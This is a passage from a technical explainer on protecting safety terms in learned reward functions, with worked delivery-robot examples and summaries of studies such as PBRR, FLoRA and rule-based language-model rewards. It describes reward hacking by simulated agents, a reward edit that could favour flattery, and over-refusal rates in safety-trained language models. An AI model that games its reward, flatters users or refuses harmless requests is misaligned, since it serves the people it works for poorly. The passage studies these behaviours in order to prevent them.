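The balanced weights still allow a trade between collisions and style. Each tunable term lies between 0 and 1, and together they can add less than the full point that a predicted collision subtracts. But a 5% chance of a collision subtracts only 0.05 points on average, which a modest gain in progress can offset. The training also adds a reward between −1 and 1 for following the intended manoeuvre, which could in principle outweigh a predicted collision by itself.

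In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients. A larger language model judged each ten-turn conversation, scoring nine therapy skills from 0 to 1 and flagging up to four safety violations, such as failing to respond to a crisis. The researchers kept the weight on every skill at 1 and changed only the safety penalty, trying values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 for each violation.

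| | Average skill | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trained with no penalty | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

A penalty of 0.1 is small. The judge originally rated each skill from 0 to 6, so one extra point on a single skill adds about 0.17 to the reward, more than enough to offset the penalty for a violation. The penalty still cut violations by about 70% compared with training without it, probably because a chatbot can respond properly to a crisis without giving up much therapeutic skill. The delivery robot's contact penalty is more easily outweighed because the safer route is slower. The effect of a fixed penalty therefore depends on how much other reward the agent must give up to avoid it.

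Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. The researchers attribute this to the penalties pushing the total reward below zero early on and discouraging exploration. Scale invariance applies to the best policy and does not guarantee that training will reach it.

The skill scores show the same problem. With no safety penalty, the reward is just the skill terms, so an optimal policy would have the highest possible skill total. But the model trained with a penalty scored higher than the one trained without it. Either training without the penalty stopped short of the optimum, or the difference was noise. The limit on the frozen loss is therefore only approximate for a policy from a real training run.

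The penalty also applies to what the judge flags, which may differ from what a clinician would consider unsafe. Two practitioners trained in the therapy found an average violation rate of 0.20 for the final model, compared with the judge's 0.13. Both put the untrained model at 0.38.

### Fixing the outcome and freeing the weight

The main rival to freezing a weight is to fix a limit on the outcome and let the weight change as needed to meet it. This is constrained reinforcement learning, which Skalse and colleagues list among the possible alternatives to optimising a reward. A common method replaces the frozen contact penalty with a multiplier, λ, and updates it from the robot's behaviour:

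λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the measured contact risk, d is the limit and α is a step size. The penalty grows while contact risk is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

Suppose the progress weight is 1.61, the limit is one unit of contact per delivery, and α is 0.1. Without any contact penalty, route A scores 3.44 more than route B, so the robot takes A whenever λ is below 3.44 / 3, or about 1.15. Starting from λ = 1, it takes A, and the excess of two units raises λ to 1.2. It then takes B, which lowers λ to 1.1. After a few deliveries, the robot takes A once for every two times it takes B, and contact risk averages exactly one unit.

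Raising the progress weight to 10 would not change the result, because λ would keep rising until contact risk fell to the limit. Adding a reward for minutes spent in the busy corridor would not cancel the limit either. The advantage over a frozen weight is that the operator specifies a result and doesn't have to predict which weight will produce it.

But the limit applies only to the average. One delivery in three still has three units of contact risk, which may be unacceptable if a single bad delivery can injure someone. The multiplier also takes time to adjust. At a progress weight of 10, it has to rise from 1 to above 12.3, which takes 57 deliveries, all on route A. A larger step size would shorten this period but make the multiplier swing more. Running the adjustment in simulation avoids real collisions if the simulation is accurate.

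If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier rises indefinitely and contact risk eventually outweighs everything else. If the limit is easy to meet, the multiplier falls to zero and the reward no longer favours the safer of two acceptable routes. An operator can fix the second problem by keeping the ordinary contact penalty as a minimum and adding the multiplier to it.

### Putting one objective strictly first

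Jia and How replace the exchange rate with a strict order of priority, so that no gain on a lower objective can compensate for a loss on a higher one. They argue that a weighted sum cannot guarantee this order because it always sets a finite exchange rate between objectives. Weights that preserve the order on a short route may fail on a long one, where the penalties for crossing lawns can add up to much more.

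They applied this to a simulated delivery robot with an existing navigation policy, which they did not retrain. The robot should above all avoid steps it cannot climb, and then stay off lawns. At each planning step, the policy proposes 16 paths, and the method adjusts each path in small steps. If g is the cost of impassable ground and f is the cost of crossing lawns, each adjustment follows the direction that reduces f + λg, with

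λ = max((φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|², 0)

The gradients ∇f and ∇g describe how the two costs change as the path moves, and φ is the rate at which g has to fall. If reducing the lawn cost already lowers g fast enough, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to achieve the required rate. For example, if φ = 1, ∇f·∇g = −2 and |∇g|² = 4, then λ is 0.75. Doubling the weight on lawns changes ∇f·∇g to −4 and raises λ to 1.25, so g still falls at the required rate.

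The robot then chooses among the adjusted paths. It first keeps those whose g is within a small tolerance of the lowest. Of these, it keeps the ones whose f is close to the lowest, and finally it considers progress towards the goal.

The researchers compared this with weighted sums on 60 deliveries, repeated three times. They tested 12 combinations of weight and step size on seven deliveries and used the best three for the comparison. The table gives averages per repeat.

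| Method | Goals reached (of 60) | Lawn crossed (m) | Deliveries with no lawn | Failures at a high step | Distance driven (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Priority order for choosing paths only | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 27.2 |
| Three best weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Full method | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

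The full method did better on both objectives but drove about 9 metres further per delivery. Some of that extra distance may come from deliveries in which the other methods got stuck early. In three of its 180 deliveries, the full method followed low-cost ground into a dead end, because it adjusts paths locally and cannot tell whether the robot can get out again. The protection for the higher objective is also approximate, since the gradients describe only small changes to a path.

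A strict order can be too rigid. If contact risk comes first for the hospital robot, a route with almost no contact risk loses to one with none, however slow that one is. Standing still might even rank highest. Jia and How had to prevent the adjustments from lowering the costs by pulling the path back towards the robot. Their tolerances make the order less rigid, but someone has to choose how much extra risk counts as negligible. Because the method compares the available paths only with each other, it will choose the least bad path even when all of them are dangerous.

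### Preferences that cannot override a safety condition

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) lets preferences change the weights but scores behaviours so that no positive weights can put an unsafe behaviour above a safe one. The designer writes each requirement as a condition with a margin, which is positive when the behaviour meets the condition and negative when it doesn't. When a behaviour must meet several conditions, its score is the smallest weighted margin.

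Suppose the hospital requires contact risk below 2 and progress above 5. Route A has margins of −1 and 5, and route B has margins of 2 and 1. Their scores are

A: min(−w₁, 5w₂) = −w₁

B: min(2w₁, w₂)

With positive weights, A always has a negative score and B a positive one. Raising the weight on progress cannot change this, because a large margin on one condition never offsets a failure on another. Preferences still affect the ranking of routes that meet both conditions. The researchers fit the weights by taking logarithms, which turn the products of weights and margins into sums. A standard solver can then find the weights that agree with the most comparisons.

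This protects the safety conditions without freezing any weights, but it relies on fixed thresholds. If the hospital sets the contact limit at 4 instead of 2, route A counts as safe and can outrank B. The smallest-margin rule is also unaffected by improvements to any condition but the weakest, so it cannot represent the preferences of someone who would accept a little less comfort for a much faster delivery.

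A separate safety filter corrects unsafe actions without changing the reward function. A control barrier function does this with a quantity h that is positive in safe situations and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The controller may reduce h only at a limited rate, which falls to zero as h does. If h is the robot's distance from a trolley minus half a metre, and the maximum rate is h per second, the robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only 0.1 metres per second from 0.6 metres away.

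Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used preferences to tune such a filter for a four-legged robot. The filter guarantees safety if the model is exact and the measurements are perfect. Real robots have neither, so the filter needs extra margins for disturbances and measurement errors. Combining worst-case margins makes the robot extremely cautious. According to the paper, engineers usually get good performance by giving up the theoretical guarantee and tuning the margins.

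In the method, a person compares the robot's behaviours and labels each one safe or unsafe. The method then tends to avoid settings that it expects the person to call unsafe, but does not rule them out. The guarantee for measurement errors holds only if the margins are above certain minimum values, so it is lost if the person's preferences push the margins below those values. An operator who wants to keep the guarantee has to freeze the minimums, and so must again divide parameters into tunable and frozen, now within the filter.

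### When limits on the tunable weights are enough

A weighted sum can behave like a priority order if the operator knows the most that the tunable terms can gain. Suppose the hospital caps the progress weight at 1.5 and the smoothness weight at 1, and the routes for any delivery differ by at most 4 units of progress and 3 of smoothness. Choosing one route over another can then gain at most 1.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 9 points from the tunable terms. If the contact penalty is frozen at 10 per unit, an optimal robot that can avoid contact will never accept a whole unit of it, however preferences change the other weights within their caps.

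The present penalty of 1 is far too low for this. Raising it to 10 makes the robot much more cautious. Even with the progress weight at its cap, the robot would give up six units of progress to avoid one unit of contact. The calculation also fails if the ranges of the tunable terms grow. On deliveries three times as long, those terms might gain 27 points, enough to outweigh the penalty for two units of contact. Measuring progress as a share of the route would keep its range fixed.

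No finite penalty gives avoiding contact strict priority when the robot can accept a small risk of contact in exchange for other reward. At a penalty of 10 per unit of contact, a gain of more than half a point justifies a 5% chance of one unit. Capped weights are adequate if the hospital would accept that trade. Otherwise, it needs a limit on the probability of contact or a safety filter.

Jia and How's other experiments support weighted sums for tasks with predictable ranges. In a benchmark where a robot arm moves household objects, the arm's first priority was to avoid solid obstacles and its second was to keep the carried object away from certain items. The arm succeeded in 81% of attempts with a strict order and 78% with a tuned weighted sum. With the weighted sum, it carried the object slightly less far through the areas to avoid, 0.348 metres against 0.355. The researchers claim no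 advantage for their method here, because the tasks are short and the costs vary little between attempts.

They found the same in a simulation where an arm moves a rod between six fixed obstacles. Both methods reached 100% success at their best settings, but the weighted sum needed more careful tuning. The strict order stayed at 100% as its main setting varied from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum reached 100% only at an obstacle weight of 1 among those tested. With a weight of 0.01 its success rate was 45%, and with 10 or more it was 90%, partly because the arm stopped following the requested route.

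The best obstacle weight also changed when the preference influenced the path more strongly. A weight of 1 gave 100% success at the smallest of three step sizes but 56% at the largest, where a weight of 0.1 gave 73%. An operator who freezes an obstacle weight after tuning it would therefore need to test it again at the highest preference weights users can choose, as well as at those used for tuning.

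## Freezing a whole reward function and learning a correction

A mask works only if the operator knows what each parameter means, and nobody knows this for a neural reward model. If such a model represents contact risk at all, it probably does so through thousands of parameters that also affect the reward for everything else. The order of the parameters is also arbitrary, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged.

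The alternative is to freeze the complete reward function and add a new term:

r = r_frozen + g

The correction term g has its own parameters, and learning changes only those. Raising the delivery robot's progress weight by u is a special case in which g is u times progress.

Freezing a reward function and adding a learned correction g protects the frozen function only if something restricts g. Any reward function can be written in this form, because g can be the difference between it and the frozen one. If g can take any value, an optimiser can therefore cancel the frozen function and replace it with a different one.

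If the total of the correction g over any trajectory lies between −c and c, the best policy for the corrected reward gives up at most 2c of return under the frozen reward. With c = 1, the delivery robot could switch from route B, which scores 11 under the frozen reward, to a route that scores 9, but not to one that scores 8. Without a limit on g, the robot could give up any amount of frozen return.

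### Penalising corrections to pairs already ranked correctly

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* restricts g through the loss function. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a human-written reward function that leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Resulting behaviour |
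|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | The patient's health suffers |
| Merging onto a highway | Rewards the average speed of all cars | Automated cars block the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | The agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

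The correction is a neural network that adds a number to the reward for each step. To train it, PBRR first sorts the preferences into two groups. In agreeing pairs, the original reward already ranks the two trajectories as the person does. In disagreeing pairs, it does not. The loss has three parts:

L = misfit(r_frozen + g)
 + λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over the agreeing pairs
 + λ₂ × average of g(preferred trajectory)² over the disagreeing pairs

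Here g(τ) is the correction's total over trajectory τ. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps the correction near zero on both trajectories when the original reward ranked them correctly. The third applies when the original ranking was wrong. A correction could fix such a pair by raising the preferred trajectory's reward or by lowering the other's, and penalising changes to the preferred trajectory makes the optimiser lower the other's.

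Suppose the staff member prefers route A (9 points) to route B (11), and prefers the slow route at the second junction (10) to the quick one with five units of contact risk (8). The second preference already matches the frozen reward, so the loss discourages any correction to either of those routes. For the first pair, the solution with the lowest loss leaves A at 9 and lowers B by more than 2.

This suits a reward function that scores something too high, as the sprinkler reward does. The delivery robot arguably has the opposite problem, because its reward for speed is too low. Marking down route B does not directly teach it that fast routes are good. The researchers also tested original rewards that were too low for good behaviour. With these, PBRR needed more preferences in the tomato task but eventually came close to the best possible result, and it succeeded after one round in the highway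 task.

The penalties apply to a trajectory's total correction rather than to the correction at each step. Corrections of +5 at one step and −5 at another therefore incur almost no penalty, although they could change how the agent behaves at both steps.

### Penalties that fade

PBRR sets both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of agreeing pairs, so the coefficient is 1 with 10 such pairs and 0.01 with 1,000. The penalties are strongest early on, when a few preferences could otherwise distort the reward, and weaken as evidence accumulates. If the assumption that the original reward is mostly right is false, the preferences can still override that reward.

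That is sensible for repairing a faulty reward, but an operator who wants to preserve the frozen function would need λ₁ and λ₂ to grow with the dataset. If they stayed constant, a growing dataset would outweigh them, just as it outweighs a penalty on changing a single weight.

### Choosing what to compare

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward and compares its trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. A policy that optimises the current reward tends to find whatever that reward overrates, and comparing it with the reference policy exposes the fault. Suppose an agent can choose among n destinations and the reward badly overrates one of them. The optimised policy goes to that destination, so the first comparison reveals the error. Comparing random pairs of destinations would take n/2 attempts on average to include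 the overrated one.

The full algorithm first checks whether this comparison is informative enough. It keeps a set of policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, and finds the two whose features differ most in ways the data leaves uncertain. It compares the usual pair if both policies are in the set and their difference, measured the same way, is within a chosen factor, C₁, of the largest. Otherwise, it compares the most uncertain pair. When the true return is linear in known features, the total shortfall from optimal behaviour grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which matches an earlier method up to a constant.

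Computing that set is impractical for a complicated neural reward, so the experiments switch off the check by setting C₁ to zero. This guarantee therefore does not cover them. A weaker guarantee says that whenever a round leaves the policy unchanged, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy. It requires answers that are free of noise, cover every pair of trajectories and reflect how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour. This proof that PBRR serves the person's goal also assumes, among other things, that λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero, which removes the protection for the frozen function.

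### How well reward repair worked

The researchers compared PBRR with learning a reward from scratch, with learning a correction from the ordinary misfit alone, and with versions of both that kept the policy close to the reference policy. They generated the preferences with a formula based on the true reward, including some random errors. In each round, they compared every trajectory sampled from one policy with every trajectory sampled from the other, which took 361 comparisons in the tomato and highway tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the lockdown task. Making that many comparisons would be a great deal of work for a person, even though 361 comparisons involve only 38 trajectories.

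After two rounds of preferences, PBRR performed much better than every alternative in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in the highway task. Over nine runs per task, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, except in the highway task. No alternative significantly beat it after the first round.

Removing the two penalties made performance less stable and lowered the true return in all four tasks. The tomato task shows why. Its reference policy waters only three tomatoes, but people prefer that to standing at the sprinkler. Without the penalties, the correction kept raising the reward for the reference policy's steps, so the agent copied them and ignored the other tomatoes. With the penalties, the correction mostly lowered the reward for the sprinkler, and the agent looked for reward elsewhere. Removing only one penalty hurt performance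 in two tasks. The penalty for agreeing pairs mattered more for lockdowns, and the penalty for preferred trajectories mattered more for insulin.

The agreeing pairs can also block a useful correction. In one small example, the first repair leads the agent to a destination that is better than the reference policy's but not the best available. The next preference agrees with the original ranking, so the loss discourages further changes, and the agent never discovers that the reward underrates a third destination. PBRR also failed when the researchers replaced the original reward in the tomato task with a random neural network. In the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

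These experiments measured the true return, because their purpose was to fix a bad reward. They support the claim that penalising unnecessary corrections helps an agent learn from limited feedback. They did not test whether a safety term inside the frozen reward still has its intended effect.

### Limiting the size of each correction

*Residual Reward Models* puts a hard limit on g. Its reward is

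r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

where s is the situation, a is the action, r⁰ is the frozen prior reward and r′ is the learned correction, or residual. The correction also receives the value of the prior reward as an input. Its last operation is the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so a single step's correction can never exceed 1 in either direction.

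The limit applies to each step, so the correction can add up over an episode. In the researchers' 500-step manipulation tasks, it can change the difference between two episodes by as much as 1,000 points if later steps count as much as earlier ones. A one-off collision penalty of 10 in the prior reward would therefore have little protection. To protect it, an operator needs to limit the correction's total or set a much smaller limit per step.

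The effect of the limit also depends on the scale of the prior. A prior that varies by hundreds of points per step would be almost impossible to correct, while one that varies by hundredths would hardly matter. To prevent the first problem, the method divides the prior by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. If the standard deviation were 5, a collision penalty of 10 would become 2. The priors in the experiments were small enough that the division changed nothing, but an operator with a frozen safety penalty would have to check whether it shrinks the penalty.

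The researchers tried three kinds of prior: formulas written by hand, code written by the language model GPT-5, and rewards learned by imitating demonstrations. For two simulated walking robots, the handwritten prior only penalised a tilted torso, from 0 when upright to −1 when upside down, so everything about moving forward had to be learned from the preferences. This resembles constrained reward editing, in that the posture term is frozen and the reward for forward movement is learned, but the correction could still add as much as 1 at every step, enough to fully offset the posture penalty.

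### What a prior contributes

Prior rewards made learning from preferences faster. On a robot arm's button-pressing task, success stalled at 20% when an imitation reward was retrained on preferences, but reached 100% when the same reward was frozen and a correction was learned. In the tests of incomplete priors, policies trained only on the priors reached at most 60% success, and adding the correction raised this to 100%.

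Freezing the prior also helped when the preferences contained errors. The table gives final success rates for pressing the button.

| Reward | Noisy answers | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Handwritten prior plus correction | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 prior plus correction | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Imitation prior plus correction | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

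The noisy-answer tests used a different learning algorithm from the other two, so figures are comparable only within a column. The prior still gave the robot useful guidance when some answers were wrong, but at 15% wrong answers, every version succeeded less than half the time.

Two policies were tested on a real robot arm after 600,000 training steps in simulation. The one trained with a handwritten prior moved a block to a target in 85% of attempts, while the one trained without a prior never succeeded. Formulas also generated the preferences for these tests. In a separate simulated task, five volunteers made 400 comparisons, and the version with the prior again learned faster. The volunteers saw each clip's cumulative reward as a rough guide, so their answers were not fully independent of a formula.

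Another test reversed the handwritten prior, so that it rewarded the arm for moving away from the button. A policy trained on this prior alone learned nothing useful, but the corrected reward still led to 100% success. Because the correction receives the prior's value as an input, it can learn that low values go with behaviour people prefer and reverse the prior's effect. This is useful if the prior is wrong, but it also shows that a correction can overturn a completely frozen function, even when the correction is limited to 1 per step.

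In PBRR's experiments on the tomato task, a residual model showed a different weakness. It was trained only on comparisons between trajectories from its own policy, all of which headed for the sprinkler, so it learned to reward the tomatoes on the way there and never discovered the others. The original experiments used priors that mostly led towards the goal, which probably explains much of the difference in results. A frozen reward influences which trajectories the robot collects, so a poor one can prevent it from collecting the evidence that would reveal the reward's faults.

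### Adapters and catastrophic reward forgetting

Retraining a neural reward model on a small number of new preferences can damage it far beyond the behaviour those preferences concern. *FLoRA* calls this catastrophic reward forgetting. In its example, a simulated robot arm has learned to close a drawer, and 200 new preferences favour closing it from the right. Retraining the whole reward model on those preferences left high rewards only in a narrow set of situations. The robot learned to avoid the left side, but could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer.

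The preferences cover a small part of what the robot might do, but changing shared parameters to fit them also changes the reward for everything else. This is the neural-network version of unintended learning in a linear reward.

FLoRA freezes the original network and adds a small adapter to each hidden layer. If W is a layer's frozen matrix of weights and x is its input, the layer computes

h = Wx + BAx

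Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the reward initially equals the original. The product BA has low rank, so it can respond to only a few combinations of the inputs. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries, while an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 256 × 16 = 8,192, an eighth as many.

The adapters work inside the network, so their effect passes through later layers instead of appearing as a separate term in the output. An operator can still recover g by running the network with and without the adapters and subtracting one reward from the other. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly.

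Rank limits the variety of changes an adapter can make, but not their size. Multiplying B by 1,000 makes the adapter's output 1,000 times larger without changing the rank of BA. FLoRA relies on training fewer parameters to reduce overfitting, and on a setting that scales the adapter's output. On a simulated running robot, raising that setting from 0 to 1 improved the new style but reduced the return on the original task.

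### How much of the original task survived

The researchers tested FLoRA on six simulated tasks, each with a larger and a smaller set of preferences. They used a formula to choose between trajectories, with an error rate of about 10%. In the three tasks below, the new style penalised the arm for being on the left. Higher figures are better in every column.

| Task | Preferences | Original task, FLoRA | Original task, full retraining | Style, FLoRA | Style, full retraining |
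|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Close drawer | 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −3.9 | −10.7 |
| Press button | 200 | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Press button | 400 | 1,825 | 1,290 | −4.4 | −7.4 |
| Press button behind wall | 200 | 1,134 | 393 | −14 | −18 |
| Press button behind wall | 400 | 1,645 | 727 | −13.4 | −4.9 |

FLoRA's average return on the original task was higher than full retraining's in all 12 combinations of task and dataset. It also adapted better to the new style in eight of them, but worse in the other four, including the drawer task with 200 preferences. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and some varied widely, such as FLoRA's 3,576 ± 927.

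Full retraining damaged the original task even though the new preferences came from a simulated judge that scored the original task and the new style together. Another comparison method mixed the old training data with the new. It usually retained more of the original task than full retraining did, but less than FLoRA in 11 of the 12 cases. It only works if the old data is still available.

FLoRA froze every original weight, but the reward function still changed. To measure how far each method moved the drawer reward, the researchers used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences which can't affect the best policy. The distance was 0.216 for FLoRA, about two-thirds of the 0.327 for full retraining.

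The experiment that came closest to testing a safety requirement used a four-legged robot that had to follow a person without walking into them. Each version was trained in simulation with 100 preferences for staying on one side of the person, then made 20 attempts in the real world. SURF, the third method in the table, retrains the whole reward model but creates extra training data from the existing preferences.

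| | FLoRA | SURF | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |

A near collision here means that the robot's built-in collision avoidance had to activate. In 20 attempts, 10% is two near collisions and 40% is eight. The results favour FLoRA on safety, but they do not include the robot's rate before the update, so two near collisions in 20 could be an increase, a decrease or no change. The collision avoidance system, which no preference could alter, was still needed with all three rewards.

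### A few rules on top of a language model's reward

For language models, a correction can be small enough for people to read. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model that had learned only which answers people found helpful. It had seen no unsafe requests, and it could not tell a good refusal from an answer containing forbidden material. They left it as it was and added a weighted sum of rules:

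R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each feature φ is the probability that a statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request", as estimated by another language model, the grader. The grader also estimates the answer's overall class, from ideal to disallowed, which gives five more features. There are 18 to 23 features in total, depending on whether the request calls for help, a plain refusal or a more sympathetic one.

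To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 requests and ranked them according to the rules. The loss for each pair is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 5 points to a harmful answer and 3 to a polite refusal. The loss reaches zero once the refusal leads by 1 point, so the rules have to favour the refusal by at least 3. If the helpfulness model had already put the refusal 1 point ahead, the rules would not need to add anything. The fit therefore makes up any shortfall in the frozen model's margins. Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, it stops increasing the weights once every margin is at least 1 point.

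There are so few parameters that fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per category were enough for a low error rate. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader had to be a large model, since accuracy on those labels was 94% for the largest model they tried and 44% for the smallest.

This design puts two exact limits on the correction. If two answers have the same values for all the rule features, their difference in reward comes only from the helpfulness model. Because each feature lies between 0 and 1, the rules can change the difference in reward between any two answers by at most the sum of the absolute weights. Both limits apply to the grader's estimates of the features, which may be wrong for a particular answer.

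### Safety, refusals and retained ability

Mu and colleagues trained a language model with the combined reward and compared it with two others. One used only the helpfulness data, while the other added human comparisons about safety to its reward model's data. Researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
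|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| With fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules improved safety but added about one refusal per 100 harmless requests, while the human data made the model refuse far more often. Before the researchers corrected an imbalance in the human data, the model refused every harmless request in the test. Safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, so a small addition to a jointly trained reward had changed behaviour on harmless requests.

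Scores on four tests of general ability stayed about the same. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model scored 74.4% with the rules and 75.9% without them, a difference barely larger than the margin of error. This is fairly good evidence that the frozen model still influenced ordinary answers. The rules account for only part of the safety improvement, because the rule-trained model had also been trained on ideal answers before the reward was applied. Training on those answers without the rule reward improved safety too, but by less.

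The frozen model still contributed on the safety requests, since the language model refused harmless requests slightly more often when the researchers dropped the frozen model there and used the rules alone. But the rules could also override the frozen model. Adding them to the overcautious reward model that had learned from human safety data raised the share of harmless requests answered by a medium-sized language model from 75% to 92%, and lowered the share of answers without unsafe content from 99% to 96%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the original caution the operator meant to keep.

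### Fitted weights against weights set by hand

Setting the rule weights by hand would make the correction more predictable, so Mu and colleagues tried it. They gave ideal answers 1 point, acceptable answers with stylistic flaws 1/3, unacceptable or illogical ones −1/3, and disallowed ones −1. In a second version, they multiplied these numbers by 10. These are the results for the medium-sized model.

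| Rule weights | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The headings of the first two measures appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix. The table follows the paper's text, which reports that hand-set weights led to more refusals of harmless requests and could improve safety.

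With the original hand-set weights, the trained model almost completely failed to learn the ideal style of refusal. An ideal refusal earned only 2/3 of a point more than one with small flaws, and the helpfulness model's preferences probably outweighed that difference. Multiplying the weights by 10 solved most of this problem but made the trained model more cautious everywhere. Fitting the weights produced a separate weight for each feature and type of request, taking the frozen model's scores into account.

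Fitted weights balanced safety and helpfulness slightly better, with a combined score of 94.1, against 93.1 and 92.9 for the hand-set weights. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding unsafe content would choose the larger hand-set weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting, because the fitted version also used the individual statements, while the hand-set versions used only the five classes. Fitted weights may also need refitting if engineers replace the helpfulness model, since the old weights may be too small to correct the new model or larger than necessary.

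### Changing one feature inside a reward model

Rules add readable features from outside. SARM, a reward model for language models, instead makes the model's internal features readable. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. A final linear layer, the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

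r(x) = v₁z₁(x) + v₂z₂(x) + … + vₙzₙ(x)

An engineer can then change a single weight and freeze the rest, as with the delivery robot. Raising vᵢ by δ is the same as adding the correction g(x) = δ·zᵢ(x). Such an edit is appealing because it should leave irrelevant features unaffected. The formula guarantees this in a narrow sense, because no other feature or weight changes and any text in which feature i is zero keeps the same reward.

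The ranking of answers can still change, as the ranking of the delivery robot's routes did. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 2 to clear safety warnings and 1 to friendliness. An answer with a warning value of 1 and no friendliness scores 2, and an answer with no warning and a friendliness value of 1.5 scores 1.5. Raising the friendliness weight to 1.5 lifts the second answer's score to 2.25, above the first answer's 2. A language model trained on the edited reward would learn to give fewer warnings wherever friendliness can make up for the lost reward.

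A feature's label can be wrong too. If the feature called friendliness also responds to agreeing with the user, raising its weight rewards flattery. Before training, an engineer can score a stored set of answers with the old and new rewards and list the pairs whose order changes. But the list covers only answers already collected, and training on the new reward will produce others.

### Suppressing a reward locally

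A correction can also be local, changing a learned reward only in specified situations. The simplest version suppresses the reward there:

r = r_frozen − k·m

The function m is 1 in the situations the engineer wants to discourage and 0 elsewhere, and k is a positive number. Every trajectory that avoids those situations keeps its original return, and no trajectory's return increases.

Because the patch only subtracts, the best option after the edit always has a frozen return at least as high as that of the best option that avoids the patch, whatever the value of k. Suppose staff don't want the delivery robot to pass a ward where patients are sleeping, and only route B goes that way. Subtracting 5 points lowers B from 11 to 6, so the robot takes route A, which still scores 9. Subtracting 500 points would also make it take A, so the robot loses 2 points of frozen return in both cases.

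Like the earlier bound, this guarantee covers the frozen total, not each of its terms. Switching to route A adds contact risk, even though the patch has no term for contact. The engineer also needs a reliable way to recognise the situations, since a detector that mistakes other wards for this one would suppress the reward there too. If every route passes the ward, the robot can't avoid the patch, so the patch's size matters again. With a large enough penalty for each second spent there, the robot would accept any contact risk that got it past the ward sooner.

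## Detecting a wrongly frozen parameter

When a frozen value doesn't match a person's preferences, the tunable parameters shift to compensate, and the robot then behaves differently in unrelated situations, as with the rough shortcut through an empty corridor. A mismatch may be deliberate, as when a hospital chooses a stricter contact penalty than its staff would, but the operator still needs to know about it.

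Suppose the staff member's own weights for the delivery robot are (1, 1, −3), but the operator has frozen smoothness at 1 and contact at −1. Suppose also that every comparison offers a shortcut with two units of contact risk for every three of progress. By the staff member's weights, such a shortcut is worth 3 − 6 = −3. The fit can reproduce that value only through the progress weight, w:

3w − 2 = −3, so w = −1/3

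The staff member values speed, but the robot now prefers the slower of two equally smooth routes through an empty corridor. If contact risk rises by k units for each unit of progress in the data, the general result is

learned progress weight = true progress weight + k × (true contact weight − frozen contact weight)

A frozen penalty that is too strong causes the opposite error. With a true contact weight of −1 and a frozen one of −3, the same comparisons give a progress weight of 2.33. The robot would then accept a very rough ride to save a little time wherever there is nothing to bump into. Setting a penalty too high as a precaution can therefore make the robot less careful about everything else.

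### Two answers that no progress weight can satisfy

More varied comparisons can expose the error. For example, the staff member might judge two shortcuts, one that adds contact risk and one that crosses a rough floor.

| Shortcut | Worth to the staff member | Answer | Condition with contact frozen at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
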